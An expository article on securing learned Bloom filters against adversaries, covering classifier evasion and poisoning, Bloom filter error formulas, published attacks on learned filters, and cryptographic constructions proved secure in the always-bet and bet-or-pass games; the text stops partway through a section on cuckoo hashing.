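# Security guarantees that do not depend on a learned component: combining a classifier with independently secure backup structures

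## What does it mean for a guarantee not to depend on a learned component?

Many computer systems now contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Engineers add one to make the system smaller or faster, or to let it do things that nobody knows how to program. But an attacker can fool or corrupt a learned component. A designer can keep the component without relying on it for the guarantee by pairing it with a backup structure, a part built without training data that can answer or act by itself. The designer then proves a worst-case bound, which is a limit on error, resource use or harm that holds for every output the learned component could give.

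Computer scientists have applied the idea to algorithms that use predictions, neural networks that control machines, and software agents built on language models. The idea takes its most exact form in work on the Bloom filter, a compact record of a set that databases have used since the 1970s. The learned component in that work is a classifier.

### Classifiers and how attackers turn them

A classifier sorts inputs into classes. A spam classifier takes an email and computes a score between 0 and 1, which the operator can read as an estimate of the probability that the email is spam. The operator picks a threshold, say 0.8, and the program moves every email that scores at least that much to the junk folder. In general, the model is a function f, the threshold is a number τ, and the answer for an input x is yes when f(x) ≥ τ. A false positive is a yes that should have been a no, and a false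 negative is the reverse. Raising τ reduces false positives but increases false negatives. A training program adjusts f until its scores fit a collection of examples with known answers.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on such models by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage at which the attack happens. In evasion, which happens after training, the attacker alters an input until the model's answer changes, as a spammer might add harmless words to a message until its score drops below 0.8. Researchers demonstrated evasion against simple spam classifiers in 2004. The attacker does not need to see inside the model, since sending inputs and watching the answers is often enough. In poisoning, which happens during training, the attacker inserts or changes some of the training examples so that the finished model errs in a way that suits the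 attacker. The earliest cases NIST lists are a 2006 attack on a system that generated signatures for computer worms and a 2008 attack on a spam classifier. The most powerful attackers control the model's parameters, for example by supplying a ready-made model with a hidden trigger.

People have adopted most defences for learned models because they appear to work, and stronger attacks have broken many that once looked sound. Some methods can prove something about a model's output, but they reduce accuracy or take more computing time. NIST contrasts these defences with cryptography, where designers can prove security under stated conditions. Much of cryptography rests on unproved assumptions about which computations are hard, but a cryptographer can write such an assumption in one line, which nobody can do for a spam classifier.

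### What a measured error rate covers

Engineers usually describe a classifier by its error rate on a test set. *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters, and Optimizing by Sandwiching* (Mitzenmacher, 2019) proves that this rate will very probably be close to the rate on future queries, and that the chance of a gap of a given size shrinks exponentially as both samples grow. The theorem assumes that the test set and the future queries come from the same distribution.

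An example adapted from Mitzenmacher shows how much the measured rate depends on that condition. Suppose a set of whole numbers below one million contains 500 random numbers between 1,000 and 2,000 and another 500 from elsewhere. A classifier trained to recognise members might learn to answer yes for everything between 1,000 and 2,000 and no for the rest. About 500 non-members lie in that range. If the test queries come evenly from the whole million, the classifier wrongly accepts about 0.05% of them. If real queries come only from the first hundred thousand numbers, those 500 non-members make up ten times the share of queries, and the rate is about 0.5%. (Mitzenmacher's own figures, for a complete filter built around this classifier, are 0.04% and 0.22%, somewhat lower than a direct count gives, but they also show a large increase.) An attacker who asks only about non-members between 1,000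 and 2,000 gets a false positive every time. The measured rate was correct for the test data, but it does not limit the false positive rate an attacker can cause.

### Replacing the model

A system's guarantee does not depend on a learned model f if it still holds when the attacker can choose f freely. Evasion exploits errors that f already has, and poisoning adds new ones. An attacker who chooses f can produce any wrong output that either attack could, so a guarantee that holds against this attacker needs no assumption about f's training data or test accuracy.

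*Adversary Resilient Learned Bloom Filters* (Almashaqbeh, Bishop and Tirmazi, 2024) gives notation that makes this precise. It bounds the classifier's errors with ε_p, which limits the probability that a non-member scores at or above the threshold, and ε_n, which limits the probability that a member scores below it. Replacing the model amounts to setting both bounds to 1. If the proof of a guarantee still holds, the guarantee does not depend on the learned component. The test assumes that honest parties still control everything else, including the backup structure, the code that connects it to the model and any secret keys.

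A database might keep its keys in a sorted list and use a model to guess where a key sits. An ordinary search then starts from the guess and continues until it finds the key or establishes that the key is absent. A hostile model's useless guesses make the search take longer, but the answer is still right. The guarantee of correctness therefore does not depend on the model, but a guarantee of speed does unless the designer has also capped the length of the search.

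A guarantee can also hold without protecting the performance that users wanted. *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) describes an attack on a structure of this type that approximates the positions of the keys with straight-line segments. Even in the worst case, this index provably compares well with a B+-tree, the conventional structure. In the paper's threat model, the attacker knows all the legitimate keys and can insert others before the system builds the index. Poison keys amounting to 10% of the data made the index up to 120 times larger. The worst-case guarantee still held, but the attack can remove the large advantage over a B+-tree that the index normally has and that leads people to use it.

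The idea behind the test is older than machine learning security. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) distinguishes the trusted computing base, the small amount of hardware and software that security depends on, from a much larger amount that "can misbehave without affecting security". The paper then corrects this claim by noting that when an untrusted part of the system fails, the system may refuse access that it should have granted, though it will not grant access that it should have refused. Because a failure can break one guarantee and leave another intact, each guarantee has to be checked separately against failure of the model, rather than asking whether the system as a whole is secure.

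### How a Bloom filter works

Burton Bloom devised the filter for a hyphenation program. Simple rules hyphenate most words correctly, but about one word in ten needs a table lookup. *Network Applications of Bloom Filters* (Broder and Mitzenmacher, 2004) describes how Bloom proposed keeping a small record of these exceptions. When the record wrongly included an ordinary word, the only effect was an unnecessary lookup.

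The filter consists of an array of m bits, all 0 at the start, and k hash functions. Each hash function maps an item to a position in the array that looks random but is always the same for that item. To insert an item, the program computes its k positions and sets those bits to 1. To query an item, the program computes the same positions and reads the bits. If any bit is 0, the item cannot be in the set, because inserting it would have set that bit to 1. If all are 1, the program answers yes.

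Here is the whole process with eight bits, numbered 0 to 7, and two hash functions.

| Step | Item | Positions | Array afterwards | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert | ann | 1 and 4 | 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 | |
| Insert | bob | 4 and 6 | 0 1 0 0 1 0 1 0 | |
| Query | bob | 4 and 6 | unchanged | yes, rightly |
| Query | cleo | 2 and 6 | unchanged | no, rightly |
| Query | dan | 1 and 6 | unchanged | yes, wrongly |

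Nobody inserted dan, but it looks like a member because inserting ann set bit 1 and inserting bob set bit 6. A false negative cannot arise this way, since no step turns a 1 back into a 0. Three of the eight bits are now 1, so a new item with two random positions has a 3/8 × 3/8 chance of a false positive, about 14%.

The general formula follows from the same reasoning. Inserting n items produces kn hash results. A given bit escapes all of them with probability (1 − 1/m)^(kn), which is very nearly e^(−kn/m), where e is the base of natural logarithms. So the bit is 1 with probability 1 − e^(−kn/m), and a non-member needs k such bits:

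false positive rate ≈ (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

For the small example this gives 15%. More hash functions give a non-member more chances to hit a 0, but they also fill the array faster. Broder and Mitzenmacher show that the best compromise is k = ln 2 · m/n, at which point about half the bits are 1 and the rate is (1/2)^k. Setting that equal to a target rate ε and solving for m gives the memory:

m = n log₂(1/ε) / ln 2

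Any method that records arbitrary sets with this error rate needs at least about n log₂(1/ε) bits, so a Bloom filter uses at most about 1.44 times the minimum space.

Suppose an email provider wants to record one million approved addresses with a false positive rate of 1%. The formula gives 9.6 bits per address, or 1.2 megabytes in total, with seven hash functions. The addresses themselves, at 25 characters each, would take 25 megabytes. Each further tenfold cut in the false positive rate adds 4.8 bits per address. These settings are ordinary. In the source code of LevelDB, a database library, Google recommends 10 bits per key, which gives a rate of about 0.8%. According to RocksDB's *Ribbon filter* (2021), a post by the developers of another widely used database, very large databases can use 10% or more of their memory for filters, so a classifier that could shrink the filters is attractive.

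The formula is a stronger guarantee than a measured error rate because, as Mitzenmacher stresses, it holds for any set of distinct queries chosen without knowledge of the hash functions. The number range that ruined the classifier above would make no difference to a Bloom filter. The formula does not hold against someone who can read the hash functions or the finished array, since they can pick out false positives at will. It also does not cover someone who chooses each query after seeing earlier answers, but designers can close that gap with a secret key.

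### What an attacker gains from a false positive

A 1% error rate is harmless in a hyphenation program, but Naor and Yogev's *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* describes two settings where an attacker can exploit it. In the first, a mail system checks each sender against a Bloom filter of approved addresses and marks everyone else as spam. A spammer can send test messages from invented addresses to their own account, see which get through, and use those addresses to flood other people. The second is a web proxy, a server that keeps copies of pages on a slow disk and a Bloom filter of their addresses in fast memory. Each false positive makes the proxy search the disk for a page that is not there. An attacker who times the responses can learn which requests cause false positives and send almost nothing else, until the proxy is too busy to serve anyone.

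Databases have the same problem. LevelDB and RocksDB store records on disk in sorted batches, with a Bloom filter in memory for each batch, and read a batch only when its filter indicates that the key may be there. Tirmazi (2025), in *LSM Trees in Adversarial Environments*, loaded ten million keys into each database and timed 50,000 lookups of random absent keys at different false positive rates. As the rate rose, lookup time doubled in LevelDB and grew eightfold in RocksDB.

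An attacker who can insert keys can drive the rate up by choosing ones whose k positions are all still 0. After m/k such insertions, or four in the eight-bit example, the array is full and every query returns yes. On an ordinary computer, a brute-force search for such keys filled a 4-kilobit LevelDB filter in about 11 seconds. That filter is small, with room for some 400 keys at Google's recommended setting, so the result shows only that the attack is fast at that size. *The Power of Evil Choices in Bloom Filters* demonstrates attacks on deployed software, including the Scrapy web crawler, the Dablooms spam filter and the Squid web cache, and attributes them partly to developers choosing a filter's size for the average case.

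### Two separate promises

Naor and Yogev define a Bloom filter by two properties. Completeness means that a query for any member of the set returns yes with probability 1. Soundness means that a query for any non-member returns yes with probability at most ε, taken over the random choices made in building the filter.

Completeness and soundness depend on different assumptions. If an attacker writes the hash functions, completeness still holds, because the program reads the same positions that it set earlier, whatever they are. But the attacker can break soundness by choosing functions that send every item to the same position, so that one insertion makes the filter accept everything.

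They also protect different things. In a database, a false negative gives a wrong answer, because a stored record seems not to exist, while a false positive only wastes time. On the email whitelist, a false negative sends an approved correspondent to the junk folder, and a false positive lets a spammer in. A proof of completeness does little for anyone worried about spammers, because a program that answers yes to everything is also complete.

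*The Case for Learned Index Structures* (2017) proposed the learned Bloom filter, which combines a Bloom filter with a classifier that guesses membership. This design keeps the false negative rate at exactly zero, but it aims for a chosen false positive rate on "realistic queries" and assumes that future queries will follow the same distribution as past ones. That assumption is reasonable for a database that only a company's staff can query, but poor for a spam whitelist.

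## Why does a backup filter not make a standard learned Bloom filter secure?

A Bloom filter works equally well for any set because its hash functions scatter items regardless of what they look like, but this means it can't use the patterns in many real sets to save memory. *The Case for Learned Index Structures* gives an extreme example. If a database holds every whole number from 0 to n, a program can test membership by checking whether the query is in that range, which takes almost no memory. A learned Bloom filter similarly exploits weaker patterns, using a classifier for the members it recognises and an ordinary Bloom filter for the rest.

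### Building and querying the filter

The developer builds the filter in four steps.

1. Collect the members and a sample of non-members, ideally from logs of past queries, and train a classifier f on them.
2. Choose a threshold τ, using non-members that played no part in training, so that only a small share of them score τ or more.
3. Run the finished model over every member and list those that score below τ.
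4. Insert the listed members into an ordinary Bloom filter, called the backup filter.

To answer a query x, the program computes a score f(x). If the score is at least τ, the program answers yes without checking the backup filter. Otherwise, it returns the backup filter's answer. With τ = 0.8, five queries might go as follows.

| Item | Member? | Score | Backup filter | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
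| ann | yes | 0.93 | not consulted | yes, rightly |
| bob | yes | 0.30 | yes (holds bob) | yes, rightly |
| cleo | no | 0.10 | no | no, rightly |
| dan | no | 0.20 | yes (chance match) | yes, wrongly |
| eve | no | 0.95 | not consulted | yes, wrongly |

The design saves memory because the backup filter holds only the members that the model misses. *The Case for Learned Index Structures* tested it on 1.7 million phishing addresses, for which a plain Bloom filter with a 1% false positive rate needs 2.04 megabytes. The model, a 0.026-megabyte neural network, missed 55% of the phishing addresses at a threshold that wrongly accepted 0.5% of non-members. The model and its backup filter still took only 1.31 megabytes together, a saving of 36%. For an overall false positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold had to be stricter, so the model missed 76% of the phishing addresses and the saving fell to 15%.

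### A worthless model still denies no member

The developer ran the model over every member x. If x scored at least τ, a query for x returns yes from the model. If x scored below τ, it is in the backup filter, which has no false negatives, so the query also returns yes. This holds regardless of the quality of f.

The system never rejects a member, even when the model is useless, so completeness does not depend on the learned component. If f gives every item a score of 0, all the members go into the backup filter and the system is a plain Bloom filter with some wasted computation. If f gives every item a score of 1, the backup filter is empty and the system accepts every item.

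The argument holds only if the program computes the same scores at query time as during construction. An operator who retrains the model or changes the threshold has to rebuild the backup filter, and as Mitzenmacher points out, retraining requires storing the original set. Adding a member later is easier, since the program can insert it into the backup filter if the model does not already accept it.

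A poor model can still make the filter larger or less accurate. The email provider's million approved addresses need 1.2 megabytes in a plain filter with a 1% false positive rate. If a model recognises half the addresses and wrongly accepts 0.5% of non-members, the backup filter holds the other 500,000 addresses. For a 0.5% false positive rate, it needs 11 bits per address, or 0.69 megabytes in total, so the design saves memory if the model takes less than 0.51 megabytes. If the model instead scores everything at 0, the backup filter has to hold all million addresses, and its false positive rate rises from 0.5% to about 7% if it stays at 0.69 megabytes. The developer would notice this while building the filter, but a model that gives high scores to the wrong items does more damage and is harder to notice.

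### The error formula

Let f_m be the probability that a query for a non-member scores at least τ, and let f_b be the false positive rate of the backup filter. In the email example both are 0.5%. Out of 100,000 queries for non-members, the model wrongly accepts 500. The other 99,500 go to the backup filter, which wrongly accepts 0.5% of them, or about 498. The total is 998, just under 1%. In general:

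false positive rate = f_m + (1 − f_m) f_b

Multiplying the two probabilities in the second term is valid because the backup filter's hash functions do not depend on the score. The backup filter therefore has the same false positive rate for any non-members that reach it, as long as nobody chose them using knowledge of the hash functions. *The Case for Learned Index Structures* uses the formula to divide a target rate equally between the two parts, as in the example.

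The designer can calculate the backup filter's false positive rate, f_b, from the filter's size and the number of members in it, but can only measure the classifier's false positive rate, f_m, on sample queries. Giving the backup filter more memory lowers f_b but does not change f_m.

| Model's rate f_m | Backup's rate f_b | Whole filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.9975% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% |
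| 20% | 0.5% | 20.4% |
| 20% | 0 | 20% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

*How to Train Your Filter* (Sabale, Gatterbauer and Pandey, 2026) notes that the whole filter's false positive rate cannot be lower than the model's rate, f_m. The filter's false positive rate therefore depends almost entirely on whether f_m stays at the value the developer measured.

### When the measured rate holds

Mitzenmacher's theorem, which the previous section described in words, gives the exact conditions. Let X be the false positive rate on a test set of |T| non-members, and Y the rate on |Q| future queries for non-members. If both samples come from the same distribution, X and Y are averages of independent yes-or-no outcomes with the same expected value, p = f_m + (1 − f_m) f_b. A standard result, the Chernoff bound, limits the chance that such an average strays far from p. X and Y can differ by ε only if at least one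 of them is ε/2 or more away from p, which leads to:

Pr(|X − Y| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−ε²|T|/2) + 2e^(−ε²|Q|/2)

With a million test queries and a million future ones, the chance that the two rates differ by half a percentage point or more is at most about 1 in 67,000.

The proof holds only if p is the same for both samples. Since f_b does not vary with the queries, p changes only if f_m does. Mitzenmacher observes that the queries can change without much harm if the share of non-members that score above the threshold stays about the same, but an attacker sets out to change that share. Suppose a filter has a false positive rate of 1% on ordinary queries, and attackers send one query in ten, always choosing a non-member that scores above τ. The overall rate becomes 0.9 × 1% + 10%, or 10.9%. Collecting more test data would not have helped, because it only gives a more precise estimate of p for the old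 queries.

Ordinary users can also cause such a shift. The phishing experiment used a mixture of random web addresses and legitimate ones that people might mistake for phishing pages. The learned filter saved 60% of the memory when the non-members were all random addresses, but only 21% when they were all lookalikes. The experimenters set the threshold on matching data each time, so harder queries required more memory. Had they set it on random addresses and then received lookalikes, the filter would have produced more false positives instead. When future queries may differ from past ones, the paper suggests several changes to training, including adversarial training, but leaves them to future work. Such changes might lower f_m in practice, but they would not limit it for queries that an attacker chooses.

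Mitzenmacher (2018), in *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters and Related Structures*, argues that security applications are especially likely to have this problem, because the web addresses or network traffic being checked tend to resemble the items on the list. The paper also explains why an attacker may not need to see the model. Training gives high scores to items that resemble members, so someone who knows the members can invent similar items and expect many of them to score above τ. Knowing the members of a plain Bloom filter does not help in this way, because the hash functions send similar items to unrelated positions. Dai and Shrivastava (2019), in *Adaptive Learned Bloom Filter (Ada-BF)*, also warned that inputs crafted to fool the classifier could raise the false positive rate and enable denial-of-service attacks.

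### Attacks on a filter for malicious addresses

Reviriego and colleagues tested these warnings in *Learned Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (2021). Their filter held a list of malicious web addresses, and the system would block a request if the filter returned yes. They used the same collection of 485,730 addresses as Dai and Shrivastava, about 16% of them malicious. The classifier was a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. It used 17 features of each address, such as the length of the host name and the number of dots. The learned filter used exactly as much memory as a plain Bloom filter with a 1% false positive rate, but its measured false positive rate was 0.15%.

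In the first attack, the attacker can submit addresses and see which ones the filter flags, but knows nothing about how the filter works. The attacker takes a flagged address and makes a small random change to it. In 1,000 trials by Reviriego and colleagues, the filter also flagged the altered address 92% of the time, about 600 times the rate measured on ordinary non-members.

The attack does not depend on malicious starting addresses. In trials that started from a false positive, the altered address was flagged 78% of the time. The paper reports these trials separately because most of the starting addresses were truly malicious, and one could argue that a security filter should flag close variants of those.

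The second attack assumes that the attacker knows the features and the model. The experimenters took 1,000 harmless addresses and changed the three features that most influenced the score. This produced a false positive in 7.5% of cases at the threshold used for the main results, 0.86, and in 99.2% at a lower threshold of 0.58. Raising the threshold was therefore a good defence against this attack but a poor one against the first, which succeeded 99.3% of the time at the lower threshold. An attacker with a copy of the model could still do better than 7.5% by running the first attack privately and submitting only the addresses that work.

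These percentages come from one data set and one kind of model, and the choice of features probably helped the attacker. Most of the 17 features count characters or measure lengths. The random change in the first attack swapped two characters, which often leaves every count and length, and therefore the score, unchanged. A network that reads the characters in order, like the one in the phishing experiment, might be harder to fool this way. It would still have to give similar scores to similar addresses, because that is how a classifier recognises members without storing them.

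A plain Bloom filter does not have this weakness. Changing one character of a false positive changes its hash positions, so the altered item has only the usual small chance of being another false positive. To collect 1,000 false positives from a plain filter with a 1% rate, an attacker needs about 100,000 queries, which an operator might notice. If the operator finds such a collection in use, they can make it useless by rebuilding the filter with a new random number added to every item before hashing. Retraining a classifier is not as effective, because Reviriego and colleagues expect an item that scores highly on one model to score highly on its replacement too.

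### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can add examples to the training data can cause errors without searching for items that already score highly. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Learned Bloom Filters for Malicious URL Detection* (2025) reports experiments on real collections of web addresses in which poisoned data caused learned filters to misidentify items. In the standard design, these errors can only be false positives, such as blocking a legitimate shop, because the developer fills the backup filter after training with every listed address that the poisoned model misses. This assumes that the attacker has not also tampered with the list. Poisoning can also make the model miss more listed addresses, which makes the backup filter larger or less accurate.

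The paper proposes a Defensive Learned Bloom Filter to "diminish the influence of data poisoning" and reports that it performs better than other learned filters. Reducing that influence is useful, but a worst-case bound would have to hold even if f_m were 1. The paper's claim for its defence includes no such bound, so the defence as described still relies on the model. Clean training data would not be enough either, because Reviriego and colleagues needed no poisoning for their attacks.

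*Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) attributes the weaknesses of learned data structures in general to fitting a model to past data, which creates new flows of information, and to tuning it for average performance, which makes the worst case worse. Both causes come from the training that makes a learned filter small, which suggests that better training alone is unlikely to remove them.

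### Securing only the backup

Securing the backup filter does not prevent the classifier's false positives, because an item that scores above τ is accepted without reaching the backup filter. Designers can give the backup filter a secret key so that attackers cannot predict its false positives. But even if this reduced f_b to 0, the false positive rate of the whole system would still be f_m, which can be close to 1 on queries the attacker chooses. Almashaqbeh and colleagues therefore warn that a learned filter with a secure backup is not necessarily secure.

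The system that Reviriego and colleagues attacked was already close to this ideal case. Its backup filter used 622,019 bits for only 14,065 addresses, or 44 bits each, which by the standard formula gives a false positive rate below one in a billion. Practically all of the measured 0.15% false positive rate therefore came from the model, and the attack worked 92% of the time despite the almost perfect backup filter.

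Reviriego and colleagues suggest two repairs. The first is to monitor the share of lookups that return yes, which is normally small, and switch to a plain Bloom filter when it jumps. They concede that switching may be impractical. The operator would have to either keep a plain filter in memory permanently, which removes the memory saving, or keep the full list of members and build a filter after the alarm. An attacker could also avoid the alarm by hiding a few false positives among many ordinary queries.

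The other repair is a second backup filter for items that score above τ. It would store the members that score above τ, and the system would accept a high-scoring item only if this filter also accepted it. Almashaqbeh and colleagues point out that neither repair came with a security proof or an experiment to show how well it works.

A short calculation supports the second one, within limits. Let f_a be the false positive rate of the added filter. A high-scoring non-member now gets a yes with probability f_a, where before it always did, so the overall rate becomes:

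f_m f_a + (1 − f_m) f_b

This is a weighted average of f_a and f_b, so it cannot exceed the larger of them, whatever f_m is. In the email example, an added filter with a 5% false positive rate for the 500,000 recognised addresses would take 0.39 megabytes, bringing the two filters to 1.08 megabytes. That would leave little room for the model if the total is to stay below the plain filter's 1.2 megabytes. But a spammer who submits only high-scoring addresses, without knowing the filter's hash functions or earlier answers, would get 5% of them accepted instead of all of them.

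A filter placed in front of the model has a similar effect. Mitzenmacher proposed this "sandwiched" version to save memory, and *Learning Filters with Certainty* (2026) describes it and the original as the two traditional designs. The first filter holds every member, and the model receives only the items that pass it, so the overall false positive rate cannot exceed the first filter's. But a first filter strict enough to meet the 1% target alone would take the same 1.2 megabytes as the plain filter, so adding the model would save no memory.

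Neither limit covers the spammer from the previous section, who tests addresses and reuses those that get through. With the 5% filter, about one high-scoring address in twenty would keep getting through until the operator rebuilt the filter. An added filter therefore has to withstand an attacker who learns from its answers. Almashaqbeh and colleagues later proved that learned filters of their own design are secure against such attackers.

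## How is a Bloom filter secured against someone who keeps querying it?

The usual analysis of a Bloom filter assumes that nobody picks queries using knowledge of its random choices. Each answer reveals something about those choices, so an attacker can use earlier answers to pick the next query.

*Bet-or-Pass*, by Naor and Oved, gives the example of a filter that divides all possible addresses into pairs and always gives both addresses in a pair the same answer. Any one address picked in advance still has only a 1% chance of being a false positive, so the filter is sound in the usual sense. But a spammer can try one address from each pair until one gets through, which takes about 100 attempts, and then knows that the other address in that pair will get through too.

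An attacker who knows the hash functions can do much the same to an ordinary Bloom filter. In the eight-bit example, if the filter accepts dan, the attacker learns that bits 1 and 6 are set. About one name in 16 hashes only to those two positions, so the attacker can hash other names privately until they find one that the filter is certain to accept.

### The always-bet game

In 2015 Naor and Yogev formulated the attacker's task as a security game, a formal contest with rules for what an attacker may see and do and what counts as winning. The game, called always-bet in later work, has five steps.

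1. The attacker chooses a set S of n items.
2. The defender builds a filter for S, using random choices that the attacker cannot see.
3. The attacker sends up to t queries, choosing each one after seeing the answers to the earlier ones.
4. The attacker names an item x* that is not in S and was not among the queries.
5. The attacker wins if the filter accepts x*.

Someone who names an item at random wins with probability about ε. The filter passes if no efficient attacker can do noticeably better:

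Pr(attacker wins) ≤ ε + negl(λ)

The security parameter λ is in practice the length of a secret key in bits. The term negl(λ) stands for a negligible quantity, one that shrinks faster than 1/λ, 1/λ² or any other fixed power of 1/λ as the key grows. An attacker is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of λ.

Letting the attacker choose the set covers a spammer who already knows every approved address. The attacker has to name a new item because an old false positive often stops working. Naor and Yogev point out that a web proxy saves the missing page after a failed lookup, and a mail provider can block an address once someone has abused it. If an old false positive keeps working, the operator needs a separate defence.

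A filter that passes the single-bet test also limits what spammers can gain by collecting addresses in bulk. Naor and Oved proved that an attacker who makes t different queries to such a filter can expect at most εt false positives, apart from a negligible excess. If some strategy did find more, a second attacker could run it, stop just before a randomly chosen query and bet on that query's item. The chance of winning would equal the strategy's average success rate, which is above ε, so the filter would have failed the game.

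A program that stores the exact set passes trivially because it has no false positives. But the email provider would then need 25 megabytes instead of 1.2, so the result is useful only if a small filter can also pass.

### Functions that look random

The spammer's trick with pairs works because the filter treats related items in related ways. A random permutation would remove such patterns. It amounts to a table that lists every possible item in one column and the same items in random order in the next. Someone who has looked up a million rows knows nothing about the next row except that it does not repeat a value already seen. But for 128-bit items, the table would have more than 10³⁸ rows, too many for anyone to store.

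A pseudorandom permutation is a program that imitates the table using a short secret key, with each key giving a different shuffle. It is also defined by a game, in which a tester submits inputs to a sealed box, sees the outputs and guesses whether the box contains the program with a random key or a truly random table. The program is pseudorandom if no efficient tester can do more than negligibly better than chance. Cryptographers treat AES, a widely used standard cipher, as a pseudorandom permutation, though nobody has proved that it is one.

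A pseudorandom function imitates a table of independent random outputs. Two items can therefore share an output, but the function can turn long items into short outputs.

### Scrambling the items first

Naor and Yogev secure a filter by putting a pseudorandom permutation P in front of it.

1. Choose a random secret key K of λ bits.
2. For every member x, compute P(K, x) and insert the result into an ordinary Bloom filter in place of x.
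3. To answer a query for x, compute P(K, x) and look up the result.

A member has the same scrambled value when it is inserted and when it is queried, so there are still no false negatives. The only extra memory is for the key, which at 128 bits adds 16 bytes to the email provider's 1.2-megabyte filter. The trick with pairs no longer works, because the scrambled versions of two partner addresses have no relation that the spammer can find.

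The proof of security first replaces P with a truly random table. The attacker's bet x* is new, so its scrambled value is random, and the earlier answers could not have helped the attacker choose it. The usual analysis therefore applies, and the filter accepts the value with probability at most ε.

The proof then replaces the table with P again. Suppose that an attacker could win 3% of the time against a filter with ε = 1%. A tester could build the filter using a sealed box, let the attacker play, and guess "program" whenever the attacker won. The tester would make that guess 3% of the time if the box held the program, and at most 1% of the time if it held the table. This gap of at least two percentage points is not negligible, so P would not be pseudorandom. The same reasoning rules out any smaller gap that is not negligible.

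This argument assumes only that the inner filter has ordinary soundness, so the method works for any filter design, including when the operator adds members between queries. Naor and Yogev wrote a version that uses the AES instructions in most modern processors and found it about as fast as unsecured filters. If the items are too long for the permutation, a pseudorandom function can replace it, with a small added risk that a non-member gets the same scrambled value as a member. For a million members and 128-bit outputs, that risk is below 1 in 10³² per query.

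The key does not lower the false positive rate. A spammer who tries new addresses still gets about one in a hundred through, but earlier successes no longer help them find another.

### Why the filter needs a hard problem

A one-way function is easy to compute, but no efficient program can take an output and find any input that produces it, except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a standard candidate, since recovering the primes from the product seems to be hard. Cryptographers can build pseudorandom functions and permutations from any one-way function, so a secured filter can be built if one-way functions exist. Naor and Yogev proved that one-way functions are also necessary for any secured filter that uses substantially less memory than the full list.

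The proof supposes that one-way functions do not exist, so an attacker can run any easy computation backwards. One such computation takes a set, the random choices for building a filter and a list of t items, then builds the filter and outputs the items with the filter's answers. An attacker who sends t random queries to the real filter has a possible output of this computation, namely the queries and their answers. Running the computation backwards from there gives a set and random choices that would have produced the same answers, and the attacker uses them to build a copy of the filter.

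The copy only has to agree with the real filter on all but a small share of items. A filter of m bits has at most 2^m possible states, and any state that disagrees on more than that share would probably have given a different answer to at least one of the t queries. With enough queries, the answers very likely rule out all such states, so the copy must be one of the accurate ones. The attacker then searches for a new item that the copy accepts, and the real filter also accepts that item with probability at least 2/3.

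The attack needs about 200m/ε₀ queries, where ε₀ = 2^(−m/n) is the lowest error rate that m bits allow for n items. For the email provider's filter this is roughly 1.5 trillion queries, too many for a practical attack on a mail system. The theorem still matters because it applies to every design. Naor and Yogev extended it to filters that randomise their answers or change their memory after each query, so adding noise cannot replace the cryptographic assumption. The limit on false positives therefore depends on the unproven assumption that one-way functions exist, while the absence of false negatives does not.

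A designer can avoid the assumption by limiting the number of queries instead of the attacker's computing power. Naor and Yogev describe a filter that withstands t queries from an attacker with unlimited computing power and uses on the order of n log(1/ε) + t bits. The operator must choose t in advance, and the construction uses at least eight bits for each planned query. For 25 million queries, these bits alone would take as much memory as the provider's full list of addresses.

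### Letting the attacker decline to bet

In the always-bet game, the attacker must name an item even when earlier answers suggest the bet will fail. Naor and Oved defined a stronger game, bet-or-pass, which has the same first three steps. The attacker can then use the answers to decide whether to name a new item or pass, and receives a profit.

| Outcome | Profit | With ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Bets, and the item is a false positive | 1/ε | 100 |
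| Bets, and the filter rejects the item | −1/(1 − ε) | −1.01 |
| Passes | 0 | 0 |

These amounts make a blind guess worth nothing on average. If the named item is a false positive with probability ε, the expected profit is:

ε × 1/ε − (1 − ε) × 1/(1 − ε) = 1 − 1 = 0

A filter is secure under this definition if no efficient attacker can expect more than a negligible profit. An attacker who always bets and wins with probability p has an expected profit of (p − ε)/(ε(1 − ε)), which is positive exactly when p is greater than ε. If attackers always had to bet, the new game would therefore be equivalent to the old one.

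Naor and Oved use a deliberately flawed filter to show what the option not to bet adds. When the filter is built, it has a 0.5% chance of accepting everything from then on. Otherwise it is a secured filter with a false positive rate of 0.5%. (The percentages are chosen here for illustration.) The overall false positive rate is 0.5% + 99.5% × 0.5%, or just under 1%. An attacker who has to bet every time wins at that rate overall, so the filter passes the always-bet game with ε = 1%.

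In bet-or-pass, the attacker first queries ten random non-members, then bets if the filter accepts all ten and passes otherwise. A working filter would accept all ten about once in 10²³ attempts, so in practice the attacker bets only against a broken filter and always wins. The expected profit is about 0.5% × 100 = 0.5, which is not negligible.

The difference matters to anyone who runs many filters. Suppose a company has 1,000 web proxies, each with a separately built filter of this kind. On average, five of the filters accept everything. An attacker can test all the proxies, find those five and send them requests for missing pages at the same time. The average false positive rate across the company is still about 1%, but the five proxies may stop working.

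Scrambling the items does not repair this filter, because a filter that accepts everything also accepts every scrambled item. *Bet-or-Pass* (Oved, 2022), a longer thesis version of the same work, gives a second case in which scrambling is not enough. If there are few possible items and the attacker knows exactly how many false positives the filter has, the attacker can query every non-member except one. They can then count the false positives to work out whether the last item is one too.

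Passing bet-or-pass also limits suspicious runs of errors. Naor and Oved define a monotone test as any efficient check on a sequence of answers that extra false positives can trigger but never cancel, such as a check for ten false positives in a row. A filter that passes bet-or-pass triggers such a test at most negligibly more often than independent coin tosses that come up yes with probability ε. Otherwise, an attacker could use the test to decide when to bet.

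### A filter that gives no warning

The filter that Naor and Oved proved secure in the stronger game adapts an earlier design by Naor and Yogev. It uses cuckoo hashing, which stores each item in one of two tables and allows it only one possible cell in each. If an item's cell is taken during construction, the item can displace the occupant, which then moves to its own cell in the other table.

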